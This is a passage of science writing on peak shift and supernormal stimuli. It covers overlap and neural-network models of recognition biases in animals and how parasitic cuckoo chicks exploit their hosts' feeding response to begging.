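Putting an S− on each side of S+ doesn't show whether inhibitory gradients or rules explain peak shift, either. *When time matters* points out that the two inhibitory gradients should then cancel, and cites a human study by Ng and colleagues that found no peak shift with this design. But no rule of the form "bluer is better" fits this training, so a rule-based explanation also predicts no peak shift.

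### When the response keeps rising

Rats can produce a steadily rising gradient, so it does not require a verbal rule. In 1975 Huff, Sherman and Cohn trained rats with two levels of noise, 78 and 87 decibels, and rewarded responses to only one of them. Rats rewarded at 87 decibels responded more the louder the noise was, and rats rewarded at 78 responded more the quieter it was.

In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, the zoologists Ghirlanda and Enquist distinguish noise from coloured light by their effects on the sense organs. Loudness is an intensity dimension because when a noise gets louder, all the receptors that respond to it respond more. Wavelength is not an intensity dimension, since changing the wavelength of a light makes some receptors respond more and others less.

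Theories based on similarity have trouble with intensity, because nothing can be more similar to S+ than S+ itself. Ghirlanda and Enquist replace similarity with overlap. They calculate the overlap of two stimuli by multiplying the activity that the two cause in each receptor and adding up the products. An animal's tendency to respond to a new stimulus then depends on that stimulus's overlap with S+ minus its overlap with S−.

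Suppose a loud S+ activates a sound receptor to a level of 0.6 and a quieter S− activates it to 0.4, while everything else in the box stays the same. A new noise's score is its overlap with S+ minus its overlap with S−. The background cancels out, so the score is 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4) times the receptor activity the noise causes. S+ scores 0.12, and a louder noise that activates the receptor to 0.9 scores 0.18. The score keeps rising with loudness until the receptor reaches its maximum response. If the quieter noise brings food instead, the sign reverses and the quietest noise scores highest.

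A detector whose response keeps rising with intensity is much easier to exploit than Spence's. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed evidence from many species in *A century of generalization* and concluded that gradients along intensity dimensions often rise without a peak, and that some new stimuli draw considerably stronger responses than familiar ones. When a change only rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, the gradient peaks close to the familiar stimulus, and the response there isn't much stronger than the response to the familiar stimulus itself.

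Size and duration are harder to classify. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats trained with a 50-centimetre panel responded more strongly to a 100-centimetre one. But in *A Step-Function in Pigeons Temporal Generalization in the Peak Shift Task*, Spetch and Cheng (1998) trained pigeons to tell 2.52-second signals from 5.67-second ones and found that the gradient was a step, which gives an exaggerated signal no advantage over an ordinary one on the same side of it. An animal's response beyond S+ therefore depends both on which negative examples were missing and on how its detector extends the response.

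### Staddon's argument about selection

Spence's S− is a stimulus that an individual animal meets and learns about. Staddon applied the idea to evolution in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (1975), arguing that natural selection can be one-sided in the same way. If errors on one side of the natural value were harmful, and no stimuli occurred beyond it on the other side, the preference could stay displaced, or keep rising, without harm.

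A gull that sits on objects much smaller than its eggs, for example, wastes time on pebbles and on eggs too small to hatch, so selection would weaken the response to small objects. But if no gull ever found an egg twice the normal size in its nest, a preference for such eggs did no harm, and later generations may still show it when an experimenter offers them a giant dummy egg.

That such a preference did no harm explains why it can persist but not why it arises. If giant eggs never occurred, selection would not have favoured a strong response to them over a weak one, and we might expect species to vary at random. The bias towards large eggs must therefore come from the detector. One simple way to respond less to small eggs is to let the response grow with size, and nothing in the gull's history would have stopped that growth at the size of a normal egg.

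Together, these two ideas predict that the exaggeration should lie on the side away from the harmful errors, so a species harmed by too much of some cue should prefer less than the natural amount. If harmful objects lie on both sides, the preference should peak near the natural value. If harmful objects appear on the side that used to be empty and stay there for many generations, the preference for exaggeration should shrink.

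A species would be evidence against the argument if it still strongly preferred exaggerated objects after its ancestors had long met harmful objects of just that kind, provided that the ancestors varied in the preference, so that selection could act on it. A preference shifted towards the harmful errors would also count against the argument. The position of the peak is a poor test, because the argument is consistent with both a shifted peak and a preference that rises without end. It is therefore consistent with the behaviour of the gull chicks that pecked most at rods far thinner than any parent's bill, but less at the thinnest rods of all.

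The argument is easy to misuse, because for any preference for large things, one can imagine a past in which small things were dangerous. A proper test has to establish what the animal's ancestors encountered, and what harm it did them, without using the preference as evidence.

### Beer bottles and polarised light

No deceiver has adjusted beer bottles or asphalt to fit an insect's detector, which makes them useful for examining Staddon's argument.

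In 1983, Gwynne and Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia mounting short brown beer bottles. They suggested that the brown glass and the small bumps near the base reflect light much as the beetles' own pitted wing covers do. Males ignored wine bottles of a slightly different brown, so size alone was not enough to attract them.

Staddon's argument fits this case easily. A male that courted smaller brown objects would have wasted time on other insects, but before there were bottles in the bush, he would have met few objects that had a female's colour and texture but were larger and shinier. This history is plausible, but it would be easy to make up afterwards. The field counts cannot show whether attraction rises with size. A better experiment would offer males real females and brown, dimpled models ranging from smaller than a female to as large as a bottle. If the males'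 interest levelled off at the size of a female, the bottle would be a mimic whose extra size adds nothing to its appeal.

The evidence about what ancestors encountered is better for insects that look for water by its polarised light. Dry ground and vegetation generally polarise light less than water does, and eggs laid there die, so mistaking a weaker polariser for water was a common and harmful error. These ancestors met almost no stronger polarisers, because nearly all surfaces that polarise light more strongly than water are recent. Natural tar seeps, like those at Rancho La Brea in Los Angeles, are older but too rare to have affected most populations.

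The overlap rule shows how a detector with this history could fail. Suppose an eye has one receptor for light that vibrates horizontally and one for light that vibrates vertically. If the total light is 1 and a share p of it is horizontally polarised, the receptors' activities are (1 + p)/2 and (1 − p)/2. Water, with p at 60 per cent, is S+, and dry ground, at 10 per cent, is S−. A new surface's score, its overlap with S+ minus its overlap with S−, is 0.25 × p. Water scores 0.15, and asphalt, at 95 per cent, scores about 0.24 even though it reflects no more light in total. The score keeps rising until p reaches 100 per cent, the physical maximum.

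Real insects may instead treat every surface above some threshold of polarisation as water, in which case asphalt would be as attractive as a pond but no more so. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would have to vary the degree of polarisation from 30 to 100 per cent while holding brightness, colour and temperature constant, which the choice tests with black plastic and cloth did not do.

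Roads and cars now provide the negative examples that were missing. Only selection can correct the insects' preference for the most strongly polarised surfaces, so Staddon's argument predicts that insects near old, busy roads will slowly lose it, as long as some individuals already have a weaker preference to pass on. The survey in western Mexico caught too few females to test that prediction.

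## Network models of recognition and their critics, 1993 to 2003

Staddon's argument explains how a preference for exaggerated objects can persist, but not why it would arise in a detector. In the early 1990s, biologists began using artificial neural networks to look for the reason. A researcher training a network, like one training a pigeon, knows every example used in training.

The zoologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak published the best-known of these models in *Nature* in 1993 to explain exaggerated male ornaments such as the peacock's tail. One established theory held that females who choose ornamented males have attractive sons, and another that only a healthy male can sustain a burdensome ornament. Enquist and Arak suggested that the preference might arise without any such benefit, as a by-product of recognising the right species. Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious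 female* reported that they had overcome a limitation of Darwin's theory, which attributed female choosiness to an aesthetic sense.

### Birds on a six-by-six retina

Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, describes the model as a network that stood for a female bird's visual system. Its input was an artificial retina of six by six cells, on which a few dark squares formed a crude bird with wings and a tail. The 36 cells fed ten "hidden" cells, which fed a single output cell. Each hidden cell multiplied each input by the weight of its connection, added up the results and passed on a signal that rose with the total. The output cell did the same, and its signal represented the female's response.

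The network had to accept a bird with a tail two squares long, which stood for a male of its own species, and reject random patterns and a bird with a tail one square long, which stood for another species. Enquist and Arak trained it by simulated evolution instead of gradient training. They started with a population of networks with random weights, scored each on how well it told the images apart, copied the best ones with small random changes, and repeated this for many generations.

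The trained networks responded to many images that were not used in training, if these roughly resembled the right bird. They responded more strongly to a bird with a longer tail than to the one they had evolved to accept, and the response grew with tail length. In a second paper that year, Arak and Enquist trained networks to distinguish flowers with petals of different lengths, and again found a bias.

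They called such biases hidden preferences, because nothing in the animal's surroundings reveals them until a mutation produces the right signal. A male that grew a longer tail would attract more females, even though preferring longer tails had never benefited the females' ancestors. Biologists still use the idea. Nautilus' *The Mate Selection Trapdoor* (2017) says that a new courtship trait hits the "evolutionary jackpot" when it triggers a hidden preference.

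### The overlap model

The bird network has 370 connections, and inspecting them does not reveal why it would prefer a long tail. Ghirlanda and Enquist designed their overlap model, which fits the rats that respond most to the loudest noise, partly as a simpler description that a person can work out by hand. In symbols, where a₁ and b₁ are the activities, between 0 and 1, that two stimuli a and b cause in the first receptor, their overlap is

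a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ...

and the response to a stimulus s rises with

d(s) = s·S+ − s·S−

In a hypothetical eye with two receptors, the rewarded stimulus S+ activates the receptors to 0.8 and 0.2, and the unrewarded S− activates them to 0.2 and 0.8.

| Stimulus | Overlap with S+ | Overlap with S− | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8), which is S− | 0.32 | 0.68 | −0.36 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
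| (0.8, 0.2), which is S+ | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The new stimulus (1, 0) scores well above S+. To see why d has no peak along this line, write the score as d(s) = s·(S+ − S−). It is a weighted sum of the receptors' activities, like the simplest kind of reward model, with weights of 0.6 and −0.6 in this example. Any point on the straight line from S− through S+ has the form

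s(x) = S− + x(S+ − S−)

where x is 0 at S− and 1 at S+. Putting this into the score gives

d(s(x)) = d(S−) + x‖S+ − S−‖²

The term ‖S+ − S−‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two stimuli, here 0.6² + 0.6², or 0.72. It is positive whenever the stimuli differ, so d rises by the same amount with each equal step along the line, both before S+ and beyond it. d stops rising only where the receptors reach their limits, which in this example is at (1, 0), when x is 4/3.

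The two activities add up to 1 in every row of the table, so the winning stimulus has more contrast but the same total light. Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed testing the model with two white lamps. An animal would get food when one lamp was bright and the other dim, but not when the two brightnesses were swapped. The model predicts that the animal will respond even more when the bright lamp is made brighter and the dim lamp dimmer, although the total light stays the same.

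Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that the ringed plover prefers black spots on a white egg because it has learned to tell a natural egg, the positive example (S+), from the sand of the nest, the negative example (S−). The egg's spots are darker than the sand and its shell is lighter, so the plover should prefer still darker spots on a still lighter shell. The choice of sand as S− is a guess made after the result was known, but it can be tested. It predicts that plovers will prefer a normal egg to a plain sand-coloured one, and the plain one to a dark egg with light spots. The 1937 experiment did not include those eggs.

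### Why other gradients have a peak

Hanson's pigeons pecked most at a light just beyond S+ and much less at lights further out. The overlap model explains both this decline and the steady rise in the rats' responses in terms of how the stimuli affect the receptors.

Because a change of wavelength raises some receptors' activity and lowers that of others, the stimuli follow a curve instead of a straight line on a graph with one axis for each receptor. Their overall intensity, which the model measures as the square root of a·a, stays about the same. (By this measure, (1, 0) is more intense than S+ in the example above, at 1 against 0.82.) The overlap of two stimuli can also be written as

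a·b = ½(‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − distance²)

where ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the two intensities. If all the test stimuli are equally intense, their overlap with S+ depends only on their distance from it, and no stimulus is closer to S+ than S+ itself. In 1960 Jenkins and Harrison trained pigeons to peck during a 1,000-hertz tone but not during silence. The birds later pecked most at about 1,000 hertz. The model gives the same result, because silence overlaps equally with every tone and so cannot push the peak either way.

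If S− is another tone or colour close to S+, the peak does move. If the receptors are evenly spaced and have bell-shaped response curves, the overlaps with S+ and S− are also bell-shaped, and the model becomes Spence's subtraction of one curve from the other.

Spence had to assume bell-shaped curves, so his theory cannot produce the rats' rising gradient. In the overlap model, the gradient's shape depends on how the stimuli affect the receptors. Ghirlanda (2002), in *Intensity generalisation*, found that several simple models can account for both bell-shaped and rising gradients once they represent stimuli realistically. The overlap model's success therefore owes more to its description of the receptors than to its overlap formula.

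The model also predicts a dip in the response just beyond S−, on the side away from S+. Pigeons rarely peck at S−, so the dip is hard to see. In 1965 Guttman avoided this problem by rewarding six pigeons for pecking at 19 colours, which raised their response to all of them. He then rewarded only one of two neighbouring colours, and the pigeons responded least to a colour beyond the unrewarded one.

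Lines at different angles are a problem for the model. An animal trained with a line at one tilt responds less as the tilt moves further from the original, in an ordinary bell-shaped gradient. But two lines that cross at their centres share only a small patch of retina whatever the angle between them, so their overlap changes too little to produce that gradient. Tilt is presumably measured at some later stage of the visual system, which a model of the receptors alone leaves out.

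In their 2003 review, Ghirlanda and Enquist reported the same two gradient shapes in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, for both learned and inherited responses. They concluded that peak shift, a bias psychologists had named in experiments on trained animals, does not differ in principle from supernormal stimulation, which ethologists had named in experiments with dummies.

A young male zebra finch learns from his parents what females and males look like. He later prefers females whose beak colour differs from his mother's in the direction away from his father's. With the mother as S+ and the father as S−, this is peak shift, but a female with such a beak could equally be called supernormal. Because the gradients are similar, an exaggerated signal can exploit either a learned or an evolved detector, to an extent limited by the gradient's shape. The similarity doesn't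 prove that learning and evolution build detectors in the same way.

### A re-run without supernormal stimuli

The biologists Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that such simple networks may not behave like the recognition systems of real animals, and so cannot reveal general principles of perception. They also doubted that the networks' response to exaggerated signals closely paralleled peak shift or supernormal stimulation.

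The original result gives some grounds for that doubt. Hanson's pigeons had a preferred colour and pecked less beyond it, whereas the bird networks responded more with every increase in tail length. The overlap model offers a possible defence, because a longer tail activates more cells of the retina and so resembles an increase in intensity. But this defence is useful only if the networks do prefer longer tails. Kamo built the same network with Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa, and they found that it did not prefer longer tails.

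Each of Kamo's populations contained 20 networks. In every generation, each network was shown 150 images. It gained a point for accepting a male of its own species and lost one for accepting a wrong bird or a random pattern. The ten best networks left two copies each. After 10,000 generations, the networks accepted the bird with the correct tail 98.1 per cent of the time and the short-tailed bird 2.6 per cent of the time. They often accepted a bird with a tail of three squares, but significantly less often than the correct one. Kamo also tested tails of intermediate length, made by shading the last square grey, and found no peak in acceptance between the whole-square lengths.

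Kamo concluded that Enquist and Arak's result was "completely wrong" and probably came from incomplete training. Enquist and Arak might have stopped training too early, selected the networks less strictly or used unsuitable random images. Their paper did not describe the procedure in enough detail to check.

Acceptance rates are also a poor way to look for exaggeration in such a well-trained network. No image could have beaten the correct bird by more than 1.9 percentage points, because no rate can exceed 100 per cent. The output cell's total input, before it was converted to a probability, would have left more room for a difference. But this ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because the long tail was accepted less often than the correct one, and a ceiling alone would have produced a tie.

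The random images may matter more. A bird with a longer tail has more dark squares, so a network could separate the two species fairly well by responding to the number of dark squares. Kamo used random images with five to eight dark squares to make that cue useless. When the random images had only two dark squares, the networks accepted a bird with extra-long wings about as often as the correct bird. Patterns with many dark squares were no longer among the negative examples, and the networks accepted them more often.

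That result fits the idea that missing negative examples leave a detector open to exaggeration, but another of Kamo's tests doesn't. Networks trained without any random images as negative examples accepted more unfamiliar patterns than before, but they still responded more strongly to the correct bird than to an exaggerated one.

### Symmetry or plain colour

In 1994, Enquist and Arak also claimed that recognition systems have a hidden preference for symmetry. An animal has to recognise an object from different positions and angles, and a symmetrical object looks the same from several of them. In their model, coloured patterns evolved together with the networks that had to recognise them, and the patterns became bright and symmetrical.

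Bullock and Cliff, in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, repeated the simulation and also got symmetrical patterns. They noticed that the simulation had shown the network each pattern rotated only by multiples of 90 degrees. Each quarter turn moves a square near one corner to the matching position near the next corner. If all four of these squares have the same colour, the network receives the same input from those positions after every turn, which makes the pattern easier to recognise. These angles had therefore favoured fourfold symmetry.

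To test this, Bullock and Cliff rotated the patterns in steps of 22.5 degrees, giving 16 orientations instead of four. More parts of the pattern now fell on the same part of the retina at different times, and the patterns evolved towards a single colour, even when they started with perfect mirror symmetry. The preference had been for uniformity, and uniform patterns happen to be symmetrical. Bullock (1997), in *Evolutionary Simulation Models*, adds that Cliff reproduced the findings with separately written code.

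Few animals display their patterns in the orientations used in the 1994 model. Bullock and Cliff point out that, to match the model, a fish would have to spend time swimming upside down, straight up and straight down, but little time at any angle in between. A bias towards uniformity would also work against complicated symmetrical markings, such as those on many birds' wings, so it can't explain them.

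The change of angles did not remove the bright colours. In both versions of the simulation, the patterns became much bolder than random ones, with each colour component close to its maximum or minimum. This may be because the weighted sum in the overlap model is largest when every receptor with a positive weight is fully on and every receptor with a negative weight is fully off, and a bold colour comes close to that. The networks had a layer of hidden cells, so their response was not a simple weighted sum, but the result looks much like the exaggeration that Ghirlanda and Enquist derived. The final colour depended on the network. For example, some patterns that started plain green ended plain blue.

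### Frogs and crickets

The easiest way to settle the objection that small networks are unlike real animals is to compare the two. The biologists Steven Phelps and Michael Ryan did this with the túngara frog, a small Central American species. Females find a mate by moving towards his call, so a researcher can play a call through a loudspeaker and see whether females approach it. In 1998 Phelps and Ryan reported that networks evolved to recognise the species' call could predict how females responded to unfamiliar calls.

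In *History influences signal recognition*, Phelps and Ryan (2000) varied the calls that the networks' ancestors had evolved to recognise. Some lineages evolved through a series of calls like those the túngara frog's ancestors probably used, and others evolved through different calls before reaching the túngara call. All the networks became equally good at recognising the final call, but they responded differently to new ones. The closer a network's history was to the frog's presumed history, the better its responses predicted the females' behaviour.

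This is good evidence that simple networks can capture some of an animal's real biases. It also counts against the strongest version of Enquist and Arak's claim, that telling two signals apart almost automatically produces a bias towards exaggeration. Networks that did the same task equally well had different hidden preferences, so knowing which signal an animal currently recognises isn't enough to predict which new signals will attract it. However, the frog studies tested responses to unfamiliar calls in general, and a network could predict these well even if no call were more attractive than the natural one.

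Later work on crickets supports both conclusions. *Modeling phonotaxis in female Gryllus bimaculatus with artificial neural networks* (Meckenhäuser, Hennig and Nawrot, 2011) showed that a network with only three hidden cells could predict how attractive female field crickets would find a song. A very small network can therefore predict a real preference, at least for a simple signal.

*A small, computationally flexible network produces the phenotypic diversity of song recognition* models the neurons that recognise songs in the same species. These neurons respond less and less during a long sound, which probably saves energy or helps the cricket recognise songs at different volumes. As a side effect, the network prefers songs in which sound fills less of the time. This hidden preference comes from the structure of the detector, but it favours less sound rather than more. Katydids, which are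 related to crickets, may have avoided the bias with a different circuit or weaker suppression of long sounds.

### Signals that evolve with the receiver

In the bird model, the images stayed the same while the networks evolved. Real signals can change too, and a signaller benefits from finding whatever the receiver overvalues.

Kamo later simulated this with receivers that learn. A new network learned to prefer the current signal, then chose between that signal and a mutant. The signal it chose passed to the next generation, where an untrained network repeated the process. Signals became more exaggerated than when networks inherited their preferences. A small bias can build up because each generation learns the latest exaggeration as its normal signal and may prefer something slightly beyond it. Although Kamo had rejected the 1993 result, other simulations supported the idea behind it. Kamo,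 Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) argued that biases in receivers can drive the evolution of costly, exaggerated signals.

In *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) examined why selection on receivers doesn't remove such biases. In their simulation, an "actor", such as a courting male, tries to get effort from a "reactor", such as a female deciding how much to invest in breeding. If the reactor makes an effort x, the actor gains x and the reactor gains x − x². The reactor therefore does best with an effort of 0.5, while the actor always gains from more effort.

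The researchers first gave reactors a separate response to every possible appearance of the actor. When only one appearance was possible, the reactors' effort settled at 0.5. When actors could evolve new appearances, effort usually rose above 0.5, and it rose further when more appearances were possible. Selection kept correcting responses to the appearances that actors were using. Responses to unused appearances didn't affect survival, so they drifted at random, some of them above 0.5. Any actor that mutated to one of those appearances had an advantage until the reactors adapted, and by then other responses had drifted.

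This table has no tendency to prefer larger or brighter signals, so a signal can exploit it without being exaggerated. No real animal could use such a table, because a sense organ with just 1,000 receptors, each either on or off, can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different patterns, far more than any brain could list. Real detectors have to generalise from the patterns they have encountered, which can push their errors in a consistent direction.

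When the researchers replaced the table with a neural network, actors still got more than 0.5, but by a smaller margin. Adding receptors to the artificial retina made reactors easier to manipulate on average, probably because it also gave actors more ways to look different.

After 150,000 generations, the researchers stopped evolution on one side at a time. The reactors evolved the best response for themselves when the actors were fixed, and the actors became better at manipulating the reactors when the reactors were fixed. William Rice had found something similar in fruit flies in 1996, when he let males evolve for 30 to 40 generations but prevented females from evolving. The males became better at mating with females that had already mated, and the females they mated with died at a higher rate.

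## Parasitic chicks that beg for more, 1998 to 2025

The contest between actors and reactors in Enquist and Arak's simulations closely resembles the one between brood parasites, which lay their eggs in other species' nests, and the hosts that raise their young. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how a female common cuckoo lays one egg in the nest of a much smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The chick hatches first and, when only a few hours old, pushes the warblers' eggs out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and two more weeks after it leaves, while it grows to six times their weight.

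Parent birds judge how much food to bring partly by how their chicks beg. Chicks beg by calling and opening their mouths wide (the open mouth is called a gape). A parasitic chick that begs more effectively gets more food, so selection has long favoured parasites that exploit the hosts' response to begging.

Begging also has three disadvantages, according to Rivers et al. (2014): it uses energy that could have gone into growth, it can attract predators, and it takes food from the chick's relatives. Rivers (2007) points out that only the first two apply to a parasitic chick, because it is unrelated to its hosts and their young. Suppose an extra meal raises a chick's chance of survival by 2 percentage points and lowers a nestmate's by 5. Full siblings share half their genes, so for a host chick the nestmate's loss counts as 2.5 points, which outweighs the 2-point gain. A parasite benefits from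 taking the meal because the nestmate's loss counts as zero for it.

Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) cite a comparison of bird species in which chicks begged harder the less closely related their nestmates were likely to be. They also mention a simpler explanation, that parasites may beg intensely because they need more food. The two explanations are compatible. In *Tricking Parents*, Rojas Ripari, Ursino and colleagues (2021) report that in most experiments parasitic chicks begged harder when hungry and less when full, so their begging still reflects need, even if they exaggerate it.

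### One chick that sounds like a brood

Reed warblers bring a lone cuckoo chick about as much food as they would bring four chicks of their own. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) tested whether the cuckoo's size was the reason. They replaced each warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick, and the warblers fed it only about as often as they would feed a single chick of their own.

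The cuckoo's call was a more likely explanation for how much the warblers fed it. A single reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, and a blackbird or thrush chick about once. A whole brood of warblers calls about 3.6 times a second, and a lone cuckoo chick about 5.6. When Davies, Kilner and Noble played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside the blackbird and thrush chicks, the warblers fed these chicks as much as they would have fed a cuckoo. Recordings of a brood of warblers had the same effect.

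To test whether any sound from a loudspeaker would increase feeding, the researchers also played calls at nests with ordinary warbler broods. The calls of one warbler chick made no difference, but those of a cuckoo chick or a whole brood increased feeding.

Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) then found that warbler parents respond to both the total area of open mouth in the nest and the total rate of calling, which together are a better guide to the chicks' hunger than either alone. A cuckoo chick has a big mouth, but it shows less gape than a brood of warblers, so it makes up the difference by calling faster.

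If the two cues add up, like those in the dummy experiments, the rule is:

feeding rate = baseline + a × gape area + b × call rate

Suppose the baseline is zero, and each unit of gape and each call per second adds 4 feeds an hour. A brood shows 4 units of gape and a cuckoo shows 2. With the call rates from 1998, the brood gets 4 × (4 + 3.6), or about 30 feeds an hour, and the cuckoo gets 4 × (2 + 5.6), also about 30. If the cuckoo called only as fast as the brood, it would get about 22. Fast calling could also make up for a small gape if the cues multiplied, as long as the gape was above zero.

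Fast calling does not always compensate in full. Rojas Ripari and colleagues describe a study of brown-headed cowbirds, a North American parasite, that grew up alone in the nests of Bell's vireos. These chicks also called faster than the hosts' young, but the vireos fed them less than they fed a typical brood.

### Mimicry or exaggeration?

The cuckoo's begging meets two of the three conditions for exploiting a detector by exaggeration. No warbler brood ever combined a single mouth with 5.6 calls a second, so the cuckoo's begging lies outside the familiar range. The warblers' response evolved as a proxy for the benefit of feeding their own young, which a cuckoo doesn't provide.

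A supernormal stimulus must draw a stronger response than the best natural input, and the cuckoo chick does not. Davies notes that hosts feed a lone cuckoo about as much as an average brood, although they work harder, at least for a short time, if someone adds chicks to their nest. A large brood of warblers therefore draws more food than a cuckoo does. On this evidence, the cuckoo mimics a brood and exaggerates one cue to make up for a shortage of the other. It looks supernormal only in comparison with a single chick, whereas the warblers' feeding rate evolved to match a brood.

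Cuckoo calls increased feeding even at nests that already held a normal brood, so the hosts' response to begging calls is not what stops the cuckoo from getting more food. Davies suggests that overstimulating the hosts may not benefit the chick, because it depends on them for about five weeks and they did not evolve to sustain an exceptional feeding rate for that long.

Sounding like four chicks may also get a cuckoo more food than exaggerating the begging of one. Parents gain little from giving a single chick more food than it can use, however hungry it seems, so selection may not have favoured a stronger response to extreme begging by one chick. Four chicks can use far more food. An ordinary chick could also imitate several chicks, but it would do all the extra calling and share the extra food with its siblings.

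Blair (2024), in *Begging Call Mimicry and Host Manipulation by Brood-Parasitic Honeyguides*, treats brood mimicry and supernormal stimulation as rival hypotheses and notes that nobody has specifically tested one against the other in the cuckoo. One test would be to play warblers begging calls at rates well above those of their largest, hungriest broods. If feeding levelled off, mimicry would explain everything the cuckoo does. If feeding kept rising, the warblers would be susceptible to exaggerated calls, whether or not cuckoos use them.

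Earlier work had found that a single chick of the honeyguides, an African family of parasites, receives as much food as a whole brood of the host's young. Blair compared recordings of two honeyguide species and found that both mimic a single host chick, although some listeners had thought a honeyguide chick sounded like several. He then looked for some other exaggerated quality in the calls, such as a rougher sound. The honeyguides' calls tended to be rougher than the host chicks', but not significantly so, and a playback experiment on a related feature of the calls gave no sign that it increased feeding. It is still unknown why the hosts bring so much food.

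### Yellow wings and red mouths

Some parasitic chicks add to what the parents see instead of what they hear. *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* (Tanaka and Ueda, 2005) describes an Asian cuckoo whose chick also gets rid of its nestmates. The chick has a patch of bare yellow skin on each wing. *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda, 2005) reports that the patch is very similar in colour to the chick's gape. The chick shows a patch when a parent arrives with food, and the hosts, small birds called red-flanked bluetails, sometimes try to feed the patch.

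When Tanaka and Ueda blackened the wing patches, the hosts brought less food. Live Science's *Murder and Deceit* reported that the patches don't look much like open mouths, but that the nest is fairly dark. The hawk-cuckoo chick may beg with its wings because predators take many of its hosts' broods and loud calling would help them find the nest.

The blackening experiment shows that the patch contributes to the hosts' response, but not that it works better than a real mouth, because a false mouth that worked equally well would have given the same result. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, came closer to the question by calculating how the colours would stimulate the receptors in a bird's eye. The parasite's gape and especially its wing patch were more visible than a host chick's gape and reflected more ultraviolet light. The researchers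 concluded that these colours could work as a supernormal stimulus, but they had not tested whether hosts respond more to them than to the colour of their own chicks.

For a long time the common cuckoo's bright red mouth was the standard example of a supernormal stimulus in a parasite. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, tested this idea by reddening the mouths of host chicks. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers, all common hosts, gave the red-mouthed chicks no more food than the others. This is strong evidence against the idea, at least for these hosts. However, the researchers matched the colour by human eyesight, so the dye may have looked different to the birds.

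Great spotted cuckoo chicks, which grow up alongside magpie chicks, have white bumps on the roof of the mouth that magpie chicks lack. Rojas Ripari and colleagues describe an experiment in which magpies fed the cuckoos less often after researchers covered the bumps with red paint. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Signal exploitation by parasitic young in birds*, use the term sensory exploitation for cases in which a parasite's signal plays no part in the hosts' own communication. Like the white stripes on the red rod shown to gull chicks, the bumps can't be an exaggerated version of a feature the birds' own species has.

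Other evidence for supernormal signals is mostly suggestive. Some African parasitic finches closely resemble their hosts' chicks but have larger mouth spots and longer begging calls, but nobody has tested whether these differences bring them more food. Grim and Honza asked in 2001 whether a supernormal stimulus influences the cuckoo's hosts, and later papers cite their study as evidence that it does. For parasites that share the nest with host chicks, Rojas Ripari and colleagues conclude that exaggerated begging is probably not decisive by itself. Being larger than the other chicks seems to matter more.

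### A limit on what hosts will tolerate

Exaggeration also carries a risk for the parasite, because a chick that begs in a way no host chick could is easier to recognise. Holen and colleagues (2001) used game theory to find out when exaggeration can last. In their model, hosts accept every chick only if the parasite's signal stays below a threshold that depends on how common parasites are. Above it, hosts that treat extreme begging as a sign of a parasite do better than hosts that accept every chick, and eventually replace them. Supernormal begging is therefore stable only where parasitism is rare enough.

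A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a threshold might exist. Suppose that 2 per cent of nests contain a parasite, that a host saves time and energy worth 1 unit by abandoning one, and that it loses 2 units if it abandons its own brood by mistake. If the parasite exaggerates moderately, a rule strict enough to catch it might also lead hosts to abandon 2 per cent of their own broods, those that happen to be unusually hungry. Hosts would then lose 0.98 × 0.02 × 2, or about 0.04 units per nest, and save only 0.02 × 1, or 0.02, so accepting every chick is better. If the parasite begs so hard that only 0.5 per cent of the hosts' own broods come close, the loss falls to about 0.01 and rejection is better. Rejection is also better against the moderate parasite if 10 per cent of nests contain one.

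In Staddon's terms, parasites that exaggerate supply the missing negative examples. In the model, the more they exaggerate, the more easily hosts can tell them apart. A parasite under this kind of selection should beg somewhat more than a host chick, but not as much as the hosts' senses would allow. The common cuckoo's restraint fits that prediction, but it fits Davies's explanation about exhausted hosts equally well. Common cuckoo hosts don't reject chicks, even when they reject odd eggs, so the threshold is hard to observe in the best-studied species.

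### Calls that suit one host and not another

Some evidence suggests that cuckoo chicks' exaggerated begging calls are tuned to particular hosts rather than equally effective on any parent bird. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) found that cuckoos in the nests of different hosts called at different rates, although the structure of the notes was the same. In 2006 Madden and Davies moved young cuckoos from reed warbler nests to dunnock nests, where the chicks developed calls like those of cuckoos that dunnocks normally raise. Dunnocks brought more food when these calls were played at their nests than when the calls of warbler-raised cuckoos were played. Reed warblers and robins showed the opposite preference. Later studies of other hosts did not find such differences in the calls, so tuning may not be general.

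Chicks of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, probably tune their begging calls themselves. Researchers moved eggs from the nests of fairy-wrens, the usual host, to thornbill nests. The chicks called like young fairy-wrens at first, but within days they called like young thornbills. Blair says the chicks try several types of call and keep using those that bring food. If so, each chick searches for calls that draw a stronger response from its own foster parents.

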